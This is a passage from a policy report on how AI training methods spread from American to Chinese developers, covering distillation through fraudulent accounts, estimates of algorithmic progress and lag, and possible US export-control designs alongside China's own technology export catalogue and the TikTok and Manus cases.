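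Distillation does not show the developer how the teacher's owner made it. An answer about February bills does not reveal the data the teacher was trained on, the environments it was trained in or the code that kept the chips running. The student is also trained only on the kinds of question the developer thought to ask, and it can copy the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher's owner releases a better model, the developer has to collect new answers or find its own way to improve. In this respect, distillation is more like buying a product than acquiring the know-how behind it, though the buyer can use the product to build its next one.

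Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models in 2025 to make training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai team warned that developers who rely on it too much would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

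### Sixteen million exchanges and six companies

These papers mostly concern small or experimental models, while the accusations about China's leading models come from American companies and officials. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from technical records and information from industry partners.

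In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to the list in a joint advisory. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said DeepSeek had used answers from American models to train its V3 and R1 models, and that its reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of this data. They also said that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

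The advisory is more specific than most official warnings because the agencies named models, periods and rough volumes. But an outsider could tell who sent the requests only from the account records, which the American companies hold. The volumes are also hard to interpret. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly 6 trillion used to pre-train Olmo 3, so distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training. It could still matter a great deal in later training, when developers use much less text and its quality counts for more.

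### How much of China's progress came from it

The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of China's AI development. In July an Anthropic executive had said that it helped narrow China's lag from 12–18 months to 6–9 months, according to a Wall Street Journal guide carried by Hindustan Times. Both statements come from interested parties, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and the government was considering sanctions against those companies.

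China's foreign ministry said that foreigners were exaggerating the issue out of malice, and Chinese officials told American ones in July that distillation is a standard technique. The accused companies had not directly denied using it when the Journal wrote in September. Moonshot made a narrower denial, attributing Kimi K3's performance to its own innovations, which could be true even if it had also distilled other models.

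Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI says it is a victim of distillation. Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters much the same, listing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Research published by companies like DeepSeek supports this view, since an outsider could not have copied the methods it describes from a chatbot's answers.

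American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes them as partly an attempt to stop users extracting a model's reasoning. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. If that is right, it is rough evidence that Z.ai depended on answers from American models more than Ball's view would suggest. It would also mean that private security measures helped delay a Chinese model without any licence requirement.

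One anonymous account of one late model can't settle the matter. GLM-5.5 is huge, with about 3 trillion weights, and developers miss release dates for many reasons. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size, and claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match much larger models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Lin that measures against distillation would mostly affect interim releases, which depend on training done after pre-training. He expected limits on rented chips to do more damage to flagship models.

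### Contracts, secrets and a blacklist

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Developers distil their own models to make smaller ones, and they commonly distil other developers' open-weight models. Legal problems arise when someone distils a closed model against its owner's wishes. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from using Claude, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. A company that breaks these terms can be sued for breach of contract. Lawyers who advise AI companies told the Journal that such a suit is possible but unattractive, because middlemen make it hard to prove who collected the answers and the model at issue would be out of date before the trial.

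Intellectual property law protects AI companies against distillation less than the word "theft" implies. Some specialists doubt that a model's answers are property in the way a book is, and a student model trained on them does not directly copy them. Trade-secret law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it forbids misrepresentation, so studying a model through fraudulent accounts could be misappropriation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company would still have to show that its model's answers revealed a secret, even though it had sold them to millions of customers.

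The government could act without a lawsuit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that Entity List designations and sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies replied with an open letter against sweeping restrictions on the technique. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese model developer on the list for distillation. In mid-November the Commerce Department answered questions from Reuters by pointing to earlier statements, including Bessent's. It added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the list that month, but for suspected diversion of chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

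Z.ai's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not stop it from distilling American models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, for other reasons, and the agencies allege that it was still collecting answers from American models on a large scale in 2026. A listing doesn't help when a supplier can't identify the customer, and it is still unsettled whether a model's answer counts as an export. A listing might still deter companies that need American suppliers or foreign investors.

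### When the company wants the leak stopped

A licence requirement makes companies ask permission for transfers they would otherwise make. Hughes and Loral wanted the Chinese rockets that launched their satellites to fly reliably, and Mercor and Surge earn money from each dataset they sell. Google, however, did not want Ding to take its designs, and Anthropic does not want Moonshot to train on Claude's answers. Both companies already have a reason to stop these transfers, and they control the logs and accounts needed to do it. The government can help them most by sharing warnings, prosecuting thieves and making it safe for competitors to compare records of suspicious accounts.

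AI companies' interests still differ from the government's in some respects. Stricter identity checks drive away honest customers, and some defences the agencies recommend, such as giving suspected distillers weaker answers, will sometimes affect legitimate users. AI companies also want to keep their own engineers but stay free to hire from other companies, so they may not support tighter rules on job changes. Above all, a company compares the cost of security with its own losses. Ding's lawyers could argue that Google had lost nothing, yet the State Department considered the theft serious enough to punish five Chinese companies. A government that worries about military uses might therefore want more security than a company would choose to pay for.

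Which remedy works also depends partly on what leaves the company. A company can monitor files and lock accounts, and a court can order someone to return documents. Distilled answers are harder to recover because training on them has already changed the student model's weights, but the owner can cut off access before the next model is trained. Neither security software nor a lawsuit does much about an engineer who resigns, takes no files and teaches a foreign team what she has learned. Google would have had little evidence to show the FBI if Ding had done only that.

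## How much a training secret is worth and how long it lasts

An engineer who takes a training method to a foreign laboratory saves the laboratory computing power and time. The savings are smaller if its own staff would soon have found an equally good method. Researchers have tried to measure how quickly training methods improve and how many months the followers are behind the leaders. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that most secrets are worth months of progress, not years.

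### Measuring a method in computing power

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much it reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. If a developer needed 30 million hours of chip time to train a model, and a new method produces an equally good one in 10 million, training has become three times as efficient. This measure allows researchers to compare improvements as different as cleaner data and a new learning algorithm. It also lets a rival compare a secret with the price of the extra chips needed to get the same result without it.

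Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early example from image recognition. Two researchers, Hernandez and Brown, rebuilt 15 models and found that developers had learned to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, with one forty-fourth of the computation. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, points out that the measured gain depends on which score researchers pick as the target. The gain looks enormous if the old method could barely reach that score with any amount of computation, but small if the old method needed only a few more chips.

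### Why the yearly estimates disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls. For language models from 2012 to 2023, it halved roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Ho and colleagues fitted equations that relate a model's errors in predicting text to its size, its training data and its date. Newer models made fewer errors than their size and data could explain, and the equations convert that difference into computation. The estimate covers only pre-training.

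The estimate of about sixfold comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The paper places many tests on a common scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test, and then tracks the computation used to reach each level of ability. Test scores also reflect the training that follows pre-training, where developers have made large gains since 2023.

The highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least computation, so it measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing ability falls. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch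 AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5.

A follower can use published papers, purchased data and another model's answers, so the catch-up figures include outside help. The figures may also be too high because developers sometimes tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions end up in training data. Newer models also do more of their reasoning when they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

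Two other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study of open-model prices that found about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Because Amodei's figure is a guess, the agreement is weaker support than a match between measurements would be. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. In that case, a company's most valuable secrets may be its datasets and training environments, and rivals can buy similar ones from the same vendors.

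A secret may also be worth less to a small laboratory than to the company that discovered it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to developers replacing an older network design with the transformer and learning to balance a model's size against the amount of text used to train it. Both changes help more as training runs grow. A method that makes a huge run three times more efficient might therefore do much less for a run a hundred times smaller.

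### How soon a rival makes up for one secret

Suppose a secret method makes training *m* times more efficient, and a rival without it improves its own methods by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the rival's efficiency has risen by *g*ᵗ. It has made up for the secret when *g*ᵗ = *m*, which gives

*t* = ln *m* / ln *g*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a method that makes training three times more efficient, this takes 12 months if the rival improves threefold a year, about 7 months if it improves sixfold, and about 5 months at 16-fold. A bigger breakthrough lasts longer, but not in proportion.

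| Gain from the secret | Rival improves 3× a year | Rival improves 6× a year | Rival improves 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3× | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |

The formula assumes that the rival improves at a steady rate, that its computing power stays the same, and that the secret would help it as much as it helps the owner. It also assumes that the rival's own discoveries replace the secret, when they might add to it. If the secret is a cleaner dataset and the rival has learned to run its chips better, the rival would still gain from the dataset after the seven months. A new discovery could also suddenly make the secret obsolete.

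The rival's rate of improvement also depends partly on government policy. The 16-fold figure includes outside help, so a government that cut off some of that help would slow the rival. If the rate fell from 16-fold to sixfold, a threefold secret would last seven months instead of five.

These figures show how long one secret stays valuable, not how long a company can stay ahead. By the time a rival has made up for the secret, it has only reached the efficiency the owner had at the start, and the owner has improved since then. If both improve sixfold a year, the rival stays seven months behind indefinitely, even though it makes up for each secret within seven months. A company can therefore keep its lead even if every secret loses its value within a year, as long as it keeps finding new ones.

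### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons between open-weight and closed models from any country, though most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares Chinese models with American ones, using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It used the same method in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks.

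| Published | Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January, overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
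| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The rows do not form a trend because the tests differ. UK AISI did find that the gap on its own tasks shrank from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. Even a single set of results can give two estimates of the gap. Epoch AI's four-month gap in May corresponded to an average difference of eight points on its index. But Epoch AI also reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take almost seven months.

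Public tests make followers look closer than they are. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. On a public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 60. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private testers may exaggerate it if they use outside companies that run the open models badly.

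All these lags measure the age of the American model that a follower has matched, not how long the follower will need to match today's best. That could take much longer after a sudden advance, and UK AISI says its result cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

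In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the new limits on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation could increase the lag to nine months. This is a forecast from news reports, and nobody has yet measured such a lag.

### Close behind without a leak

A developer can stay close behind the leaders without obtaining any of their secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, despite limited public information. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and several other developers also followed within months. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, competitors knew where to focus their effort.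 Controls on training methods can't hide the fact that an approach works unless the company also keeps the product secret.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. In some fields, they have little to work out. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, predicts that these models will stay close in coding because much code is public and a developer can easily check whether a program works. Distillation and purchased training data shorten the lag further, and neither requires the American developer's training recipe.

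The difference in computing power alone could explain the entire lag. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If the leaders' computing budgets grow about fourfold a year, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports for notable models, and their methods improve sixfold a year, their effective computing power grows about 25-fold a year. A follower with equally good methods but a tenth of the computing power would then be ln 10 / ln 25 years behind, or about nine months, which is close to the eight months CAISI measured. The calculation is crude, because a company's total spending is not the same as the size of its largest training run. But it suggests that the leading Chinese developers already have methods nearly as good as the American ones, however they got them.

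Some evidence suggests that training know-how is not leaking on a large scale. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have less need to do if they were receiving finished recipes. Staff also mostly move toward American institutions. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 still did. The other 13 could still matter a great deal, since one experienced person can carry a valuable method.

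The clearest sign of a leak would be a rival's code containing arbitrary details of an unpublished method. Two laboratories might independently discover that a model should train on less computer code early in training, but they would be unlikely to choose the same odd percentage, use the same variable names and make the same harmless mistake. Distillation could not explain such a match. But outsiders would normally need a lawsuit or an informant to see the code.

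The timing of two changes could help show whether distillation or rented chips matter more to Chinese developers. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and the American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. If distillation matters more, all Chinese developers should lose ground, including those with enough chips of their own. If chips matter more, the developers that rented them abroad should lose the most ground. Large training runs take months, so the results may not be clear until well into 2027. The hacking tests may offer an earlier hint. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers has fewer hacking answers to copy. But Moonshot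 may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but must train a new model before benefiting from a stolen method. Epoch AI estimates that this training takes roughly three months. The method then stays useful until something better replaces it.

A stolen copy of a model's weights loses value as developers release better models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of ability in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released better models. If a thief's own best model is eight points behind the stolen one on Epoch's index, and the thief improves at the leaders' pace of 14 points a year, it will match the stolen model in about seven months. A thief 28 points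 behind would need two years.

Weights are therefore worth most to a government or company that has chips but little experience, which could run a stolen model long before it could train one. A leading Chinese developer would gain more from a new training method, which it could use in its next training run, because it would soon have better models than the stolen one.

The difference between stealing a model's weights and stealing the know-how to train it is shrinking as models become useful to the people who build them. Someone who has the weights can train other models on the stolen model's outputs, and the owner can't stop them by closing an account. The stolen model can also write code and help run experiments. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the best models were speeding up AI research only slightly, but expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the weights would give a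 thief some of the help that now has to come from experienced engineers.

Ageing also matters less for some uses than for others. A chatbot company loses customers when a competitor releases something better, but a model that can break into a company's network can keep doing so until the company fixes the flaw. UK AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without the safeguards. Even a five-month delay helps defenders if they spend it repairing software.

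## How controls on training methods could be built, and which routes they would close

American officials have no rule aimed at AI training methods, but they could build one from powers they already use for chips, weapons and nuclear secrets. They could add methods to the control list, impose controls on particular companies by letter, require Americans to get a license before helping foreign developers, classify work inside private laboratories, or require developers to keep their files secure. These designs differ most in how precisely officials must describe the knowledge before anyone can obey the rule.

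### Adding training methods to the list

BIS could create a new ECCN for unpublished technology used to train advanced models. Its earlier entry, 4E091, covered only weights, so officials would have to write the description from scratch. Before listing an emerging technology, the government must also consider, under the Export Control Reform Act, whether foreign countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a student article in a Berkeley law journal, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Foreign development in particular seems to weaken the case for listing training methods, because Chinese developers already have good ones.

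The company holding the method would apply for the licence. Under the deemed-export rule, it would need a licence to share the method with many of the foreign engineers in its own offices, even if it never dealt with anyone abroad. BIS would probably approve most of these applications with security conditions, as it did for deemed exports in 2001. BIS would then depend largely on companies to report their own breaches, since someone can pass on a method in conversation.

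Adding a training method to the export control list would stop most open sales, because few companies with export lawyers would knowingly sell a listed method to a Chinese competitor without asking permission. An engineer who took a listed method to a job in Beijing would also break the law, but prosecutors would have to find out what she had told her new colleagues before they could charge her. The listing would not stop her old employer from publishing the method.

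### Letters to the companies that sell

BIS could avoid much of the drafting by telling Mercor, Surge and the other data vendors by letter that they need a licence to send RL environments to certain Chinese developers. Each letter need only name a product and a list of customers. The vendor would apply for a licence, and it would have to obey the letter at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But foreign vendors and any that received no letter could keep selling. A vendor could also keep the environment on its own servers and argue that it had exported nothing. BIS could also write to a laboratory about a particular training recipe if it knew that the recipe existed.

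Dagher proposes a broader rule under the president's emergency powers. The Justice Department would list "covered AI development services", from experts' worked reasoning to RL environments, and name the foreign developers to which the limits apply. The rule would cover data that a vendor makes to a customer's specification and exempt open-source environments and datasets available to the general public. It would therefore regulate a business relationship instead of an idea, which should help it survive a free-speech challenge. It is unclear whether the rule would cover the standard datasets that vendors sell to any customer who pays.

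Officials would have a better chance of noticing breaches here than under a list entry, because vendors send invoices and employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom might disclose a breach. Dagher points out that an existing law offers rewards of 10 to 30 per cent, paid from a $300 million fund, to people who report violations of the emergency powers act.

### A licence for helping

Section 744.6 of the EAR already restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign weapons and chip projects. BIS could extend it so that a US person needs a licence to help a Chinese developer train a large model. The individual or company giving the help would apply for the licence. The rule would cover NVIDIA engineers advising DeepSeek and an American who takes a job at Moonshot. Officials would not have to describe any training method, because the rule would restrict any help with training.

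Such controls would have to define "help". An American who fixes a fault in a free software library helps every developer that uses it, including DeepSeek. If BIS exempted public software, NVIDIA could keep helping through the software it gives away. Without an exemption, the controls would restrict much ordinary open-source work and invite free-speech lawsuits.

The rule would also miss many of the people who have the know-how. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, but other foreigners only while they are in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa could leave Google, fly to Beijing and start advising a developer there without this licence. Officials could use papers and online profiles to spot an American who openly works at a Chinese laboratory, but they would be unlikely to notice one who advises it in a weekly phone call.

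### Cleared staff in a private laboratory

The government could treat part of a laboratory's research as secret and let only cleared employees work on it. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to impose this on an unwilling company, but a company might agree in return for contracts or the use of government chips. Officials would write a guide listing the secret topics, and would have to revise it every few months as methods changed. The company would apply for approval of its premises, and its employees would apply for clearances. Because employees would sign secrecy agreements, the government would face much less legal difficulty in stopping them from publishing than in stopping outsiders.

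Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying an international limit on AI research, and several could help inspectors catch breaches inside a laboratory running a classified project. Researchers could work in secure rooms without personal devices. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on work computers or sit in the building full time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all the code and report only suspected breaches, so inspectors would not need to see the company's other secrets. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that nobody was doing forbidden work, although Scher expects a highly competent violator to get around this check.

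Scher favours automated checks, such as code review, for organisations that inspectors know about. For secret projects, he puts more trust in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. But he is concerned with forbidden experiments, which need chips, and even then he considers a cluster of fewer than eight H100s too small to detect reliably. Passing on a method needs no chips, so an inspector has little chance of catching a former employee who describes one in conversation.

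### A duty to secure the files

Congress could instead require the leading developers to protect certain files, while leaving them free to decide whom to hire and what to sell. The law would have to name the companies and the files, and set a security standard. Companies would not have to apply for licences, but they would have to report thefts and let auditors test their defences. This design suits the companies better than the others, since they already want to protect these files.

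A security duty would protect weights better than methods. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte or more, so a security team has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them, whereas a data mix is short enough to send in a text message. Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to secure, and he doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced government. Under tighter rules, Google might have caught Linwei Ding earlier, because he copied whole documents, but the rules would not affect an engineer who copies nothing. If the duty also covered customers' accounts, it would make distillation harder.

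The table rates how far each design would close each of the six routes. The ratings are judgements and assume that the rule is reasonably well enforced.

| Design | Sale or service | Movement of staff | Publication | Theft | Distillation | Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-list entry | Most | Some | None | Little | None | None |
| Letters to vendors and laboratories | Most, for companies that receive one | Little | None | None | Little | None |
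| Licence for US persons | Most American advice, but not data | Some; misses foreigners who go home | None | None | None | None |
| Classification with cleared staff | Most, for secret topics | Some | Most, for cleared staff | Some | None | None |
| Duty to secure files | None | Little; stops files but not memory | None | Some | Some, if it covers accounts | None |

No design of these controls would stop a developer from rediscovering a training method with its own engineers and chips. In a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that China cannot effectively reproduce abilities distilled from American models without advanced chips, and so wants tighter limits on those chips.

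### Three items to define

Suppose BIS drafted an entry for unpublished technology "required" to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An official would have to decide whether the entry covered each of the following.

A published optimiser is the easy case. An optimiser is the procedure for deciding how far to adjust each weight during training. Keller Jordan and colleagues published one called Muon in 2024, and Moonshot soon published a way to use it on much larger models. The entry would not cover Muon, and trying to control a method that is already public would be pointless. But a company's private settings for Muon are unpublished, even if only two numbers differ from the public ones. If those two numbers count as controlled technology, nearly every configuration file in the company does too.

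The drafters would have in mind an unpublished reinforcement learning recipe, which exists in files and which the company knows is secret. But the same recipe works on small models, so an engineer could share it as a way to train a small model. The word "required" is a bigger problem, because the company would have to find out which part of the recipe is peculiarly responsible for the model's performance. To do that, it would have to remove one element at a time and train again, which it may never have done.

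BIS could instead define the recipe by its origin, covering every unpublished method that a company has used on a listed model. The company could then work out from its own records what it may not share. This is probably the most workable definition, but it would include trivial scoring scripts and miss a better method at a start-up that trains only small models.

Neither definition covers an engineer's memory of which experiments failed, because a failed idea is not responsible for any of the model's performance and the company did not use it in the final model. A rival would still value that memory highly, because it would help the rival avoid the same failures. BIS could add "information about unsuccessful methods" to the entry, but neither the engineer nor her employer could list everything she remembers. She could also use the knowledge without explaining it. If a colleague in Beijing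 proposes an experiment she has already seen fail, she passes on that result just by advising against it.

A licence requirement for US persons who work for foreign AI developers would be simpler to apply than a control on the know-how itself, because it would cover the job regardless of what the person says in it. But it would also restrict Americans whose help reveals nothing secret.

### What closing a route would gain

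Suppose a method can reach a foreign developer by four independent routes: sale, movement of staff, theft and rediscovery. Each leaks at a rate of 0.5 a year, which means that on its own it would deliver the method after two years on average. Independent rates add up, so with *n* routes open

expected time to first transfer = 1 / (0.5 × *n*) years.

The last column gives the chance that the developer still lacks the method after seven months. A method that makes training three times more efficient stays valuable for about that long if rivals improve sixfold a year.

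| Routes open | Combined rate a year | Expected time to first transfer | Chance of no transfer in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.0 | 6 months | 31% |
| Three | 1.5 | 8 months | 42% |
| Two | 1.0 | 12 months | 56% |
| Rediscovery only | 0.5 | 24 months | 75% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the pattern is still useful. Closing the first route gains two months, the second four more, and the third another twelve. A single control therefore looks disappointing even when it works perfectly, because most of the benefit comes only after a government has closed nearly all the other routes.

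That changes if one route is much faster than the others. If know-how leaked through sales at an average rate of 1.7 times a year and through each of the other three routes at 0.1, the expected time to a leak would again be six months. Closing sales would raise it to 40 months, while closing any other route would add about ten days. A government would need to know which route is fastest before choosing a design, but the evidence on that is poor.

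Real routes are not independent either. Suppose theft and staff moves always happen together, because departing engineers take files with them. The four routes then behave like three, and the expected time is 8 months. Closing theft alone adds no delay, because the departing engineers still bring the method, but closing both routes raises the time to 12 months. Buyers may also switch routes. If a Chinese developer that can no longer buy data recruits harder, steals more and runs more of its own experiments, so that each remaining rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the ban on sales adds a delay of less than one month instead of two.

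The arithmetic also counts know-how as complete whichever route it arrives by. But a stolen file may be of little use until someone arrives who can explain it, in which case closing either route could achieve more than calculated here.

### China's list of AI techniques

China has gone further than the United States in listing AI techniques for export control. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need a licence to export, as China Daily's *New catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export published* (2025) explains. The ministry added AI to the restricted list on 28 August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered an end to dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland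 China*. LexBlog lists five additions: speech synthesis, voice recognition, automated marking of exams, AI user interfaces and personalised recommendation.

The drafters mostly avoided defining the technologies they listed. The entry on recommendation systems reads "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" in *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Read literally, that covers the software behind most shopping websites, so officials have wide discretion over which exports to stop. They have sometimes tried to be more precise. In December 2022, for example, the ministry proposed narrowing the entry on AI interfaces, which had mentioned microphone arrays and voice wake-up, to interfaces "for Chinese and minority languages", according to Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment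 to the Catalogs* (2022).

The list can also shrink. Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) counts 134 items after the December 2023 revision, down from 164. In July 2025 the ministry added several battery technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. A control makes most sense when a country leads in a technology, because foreigners then have few other places to get it.

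The recommendation entry gave Beijing a say in TikTok's future. An American law of 2024 required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The most valuable part of that business was arguably the algorithm that chooses videos. Under a deal that closed on 22 January 2026, American and other investors took 80.1 per cent of a new joint venture and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The venture will retrain the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026). A White House official said both governments had approved the deal, although Duffy (2026), in *The deal to secure TikTok’s future in the US has finally closed*, noted that Beijing had not directly addressed its final structure.

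ByteDance does not seem to have sold the algorithm. A December memo from TikTok's chief executive indicated that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee, according to the Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, note that the licence terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much source code or know-how the venture received. The control probably gave ByteDance more leverage to keep ownership, but it did not keep the algorithm out of the United States, where TikTok had been using it for years.

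Beijing acted much more forcefully over Manus, a start-up whose software carries out tasks such as market research on its own. Its founders started the company in China, then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. Chinese officials began to investigate whether the deal broke export control and technology transfer law (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). In March they stopped two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April, after the deal had closed, China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo it.

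Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Later that month it began hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had left the year before. In October, Yu (2026) wrote in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* that the company's failed attempt to find opportunities outside China had left the industry unsure what it would do next.

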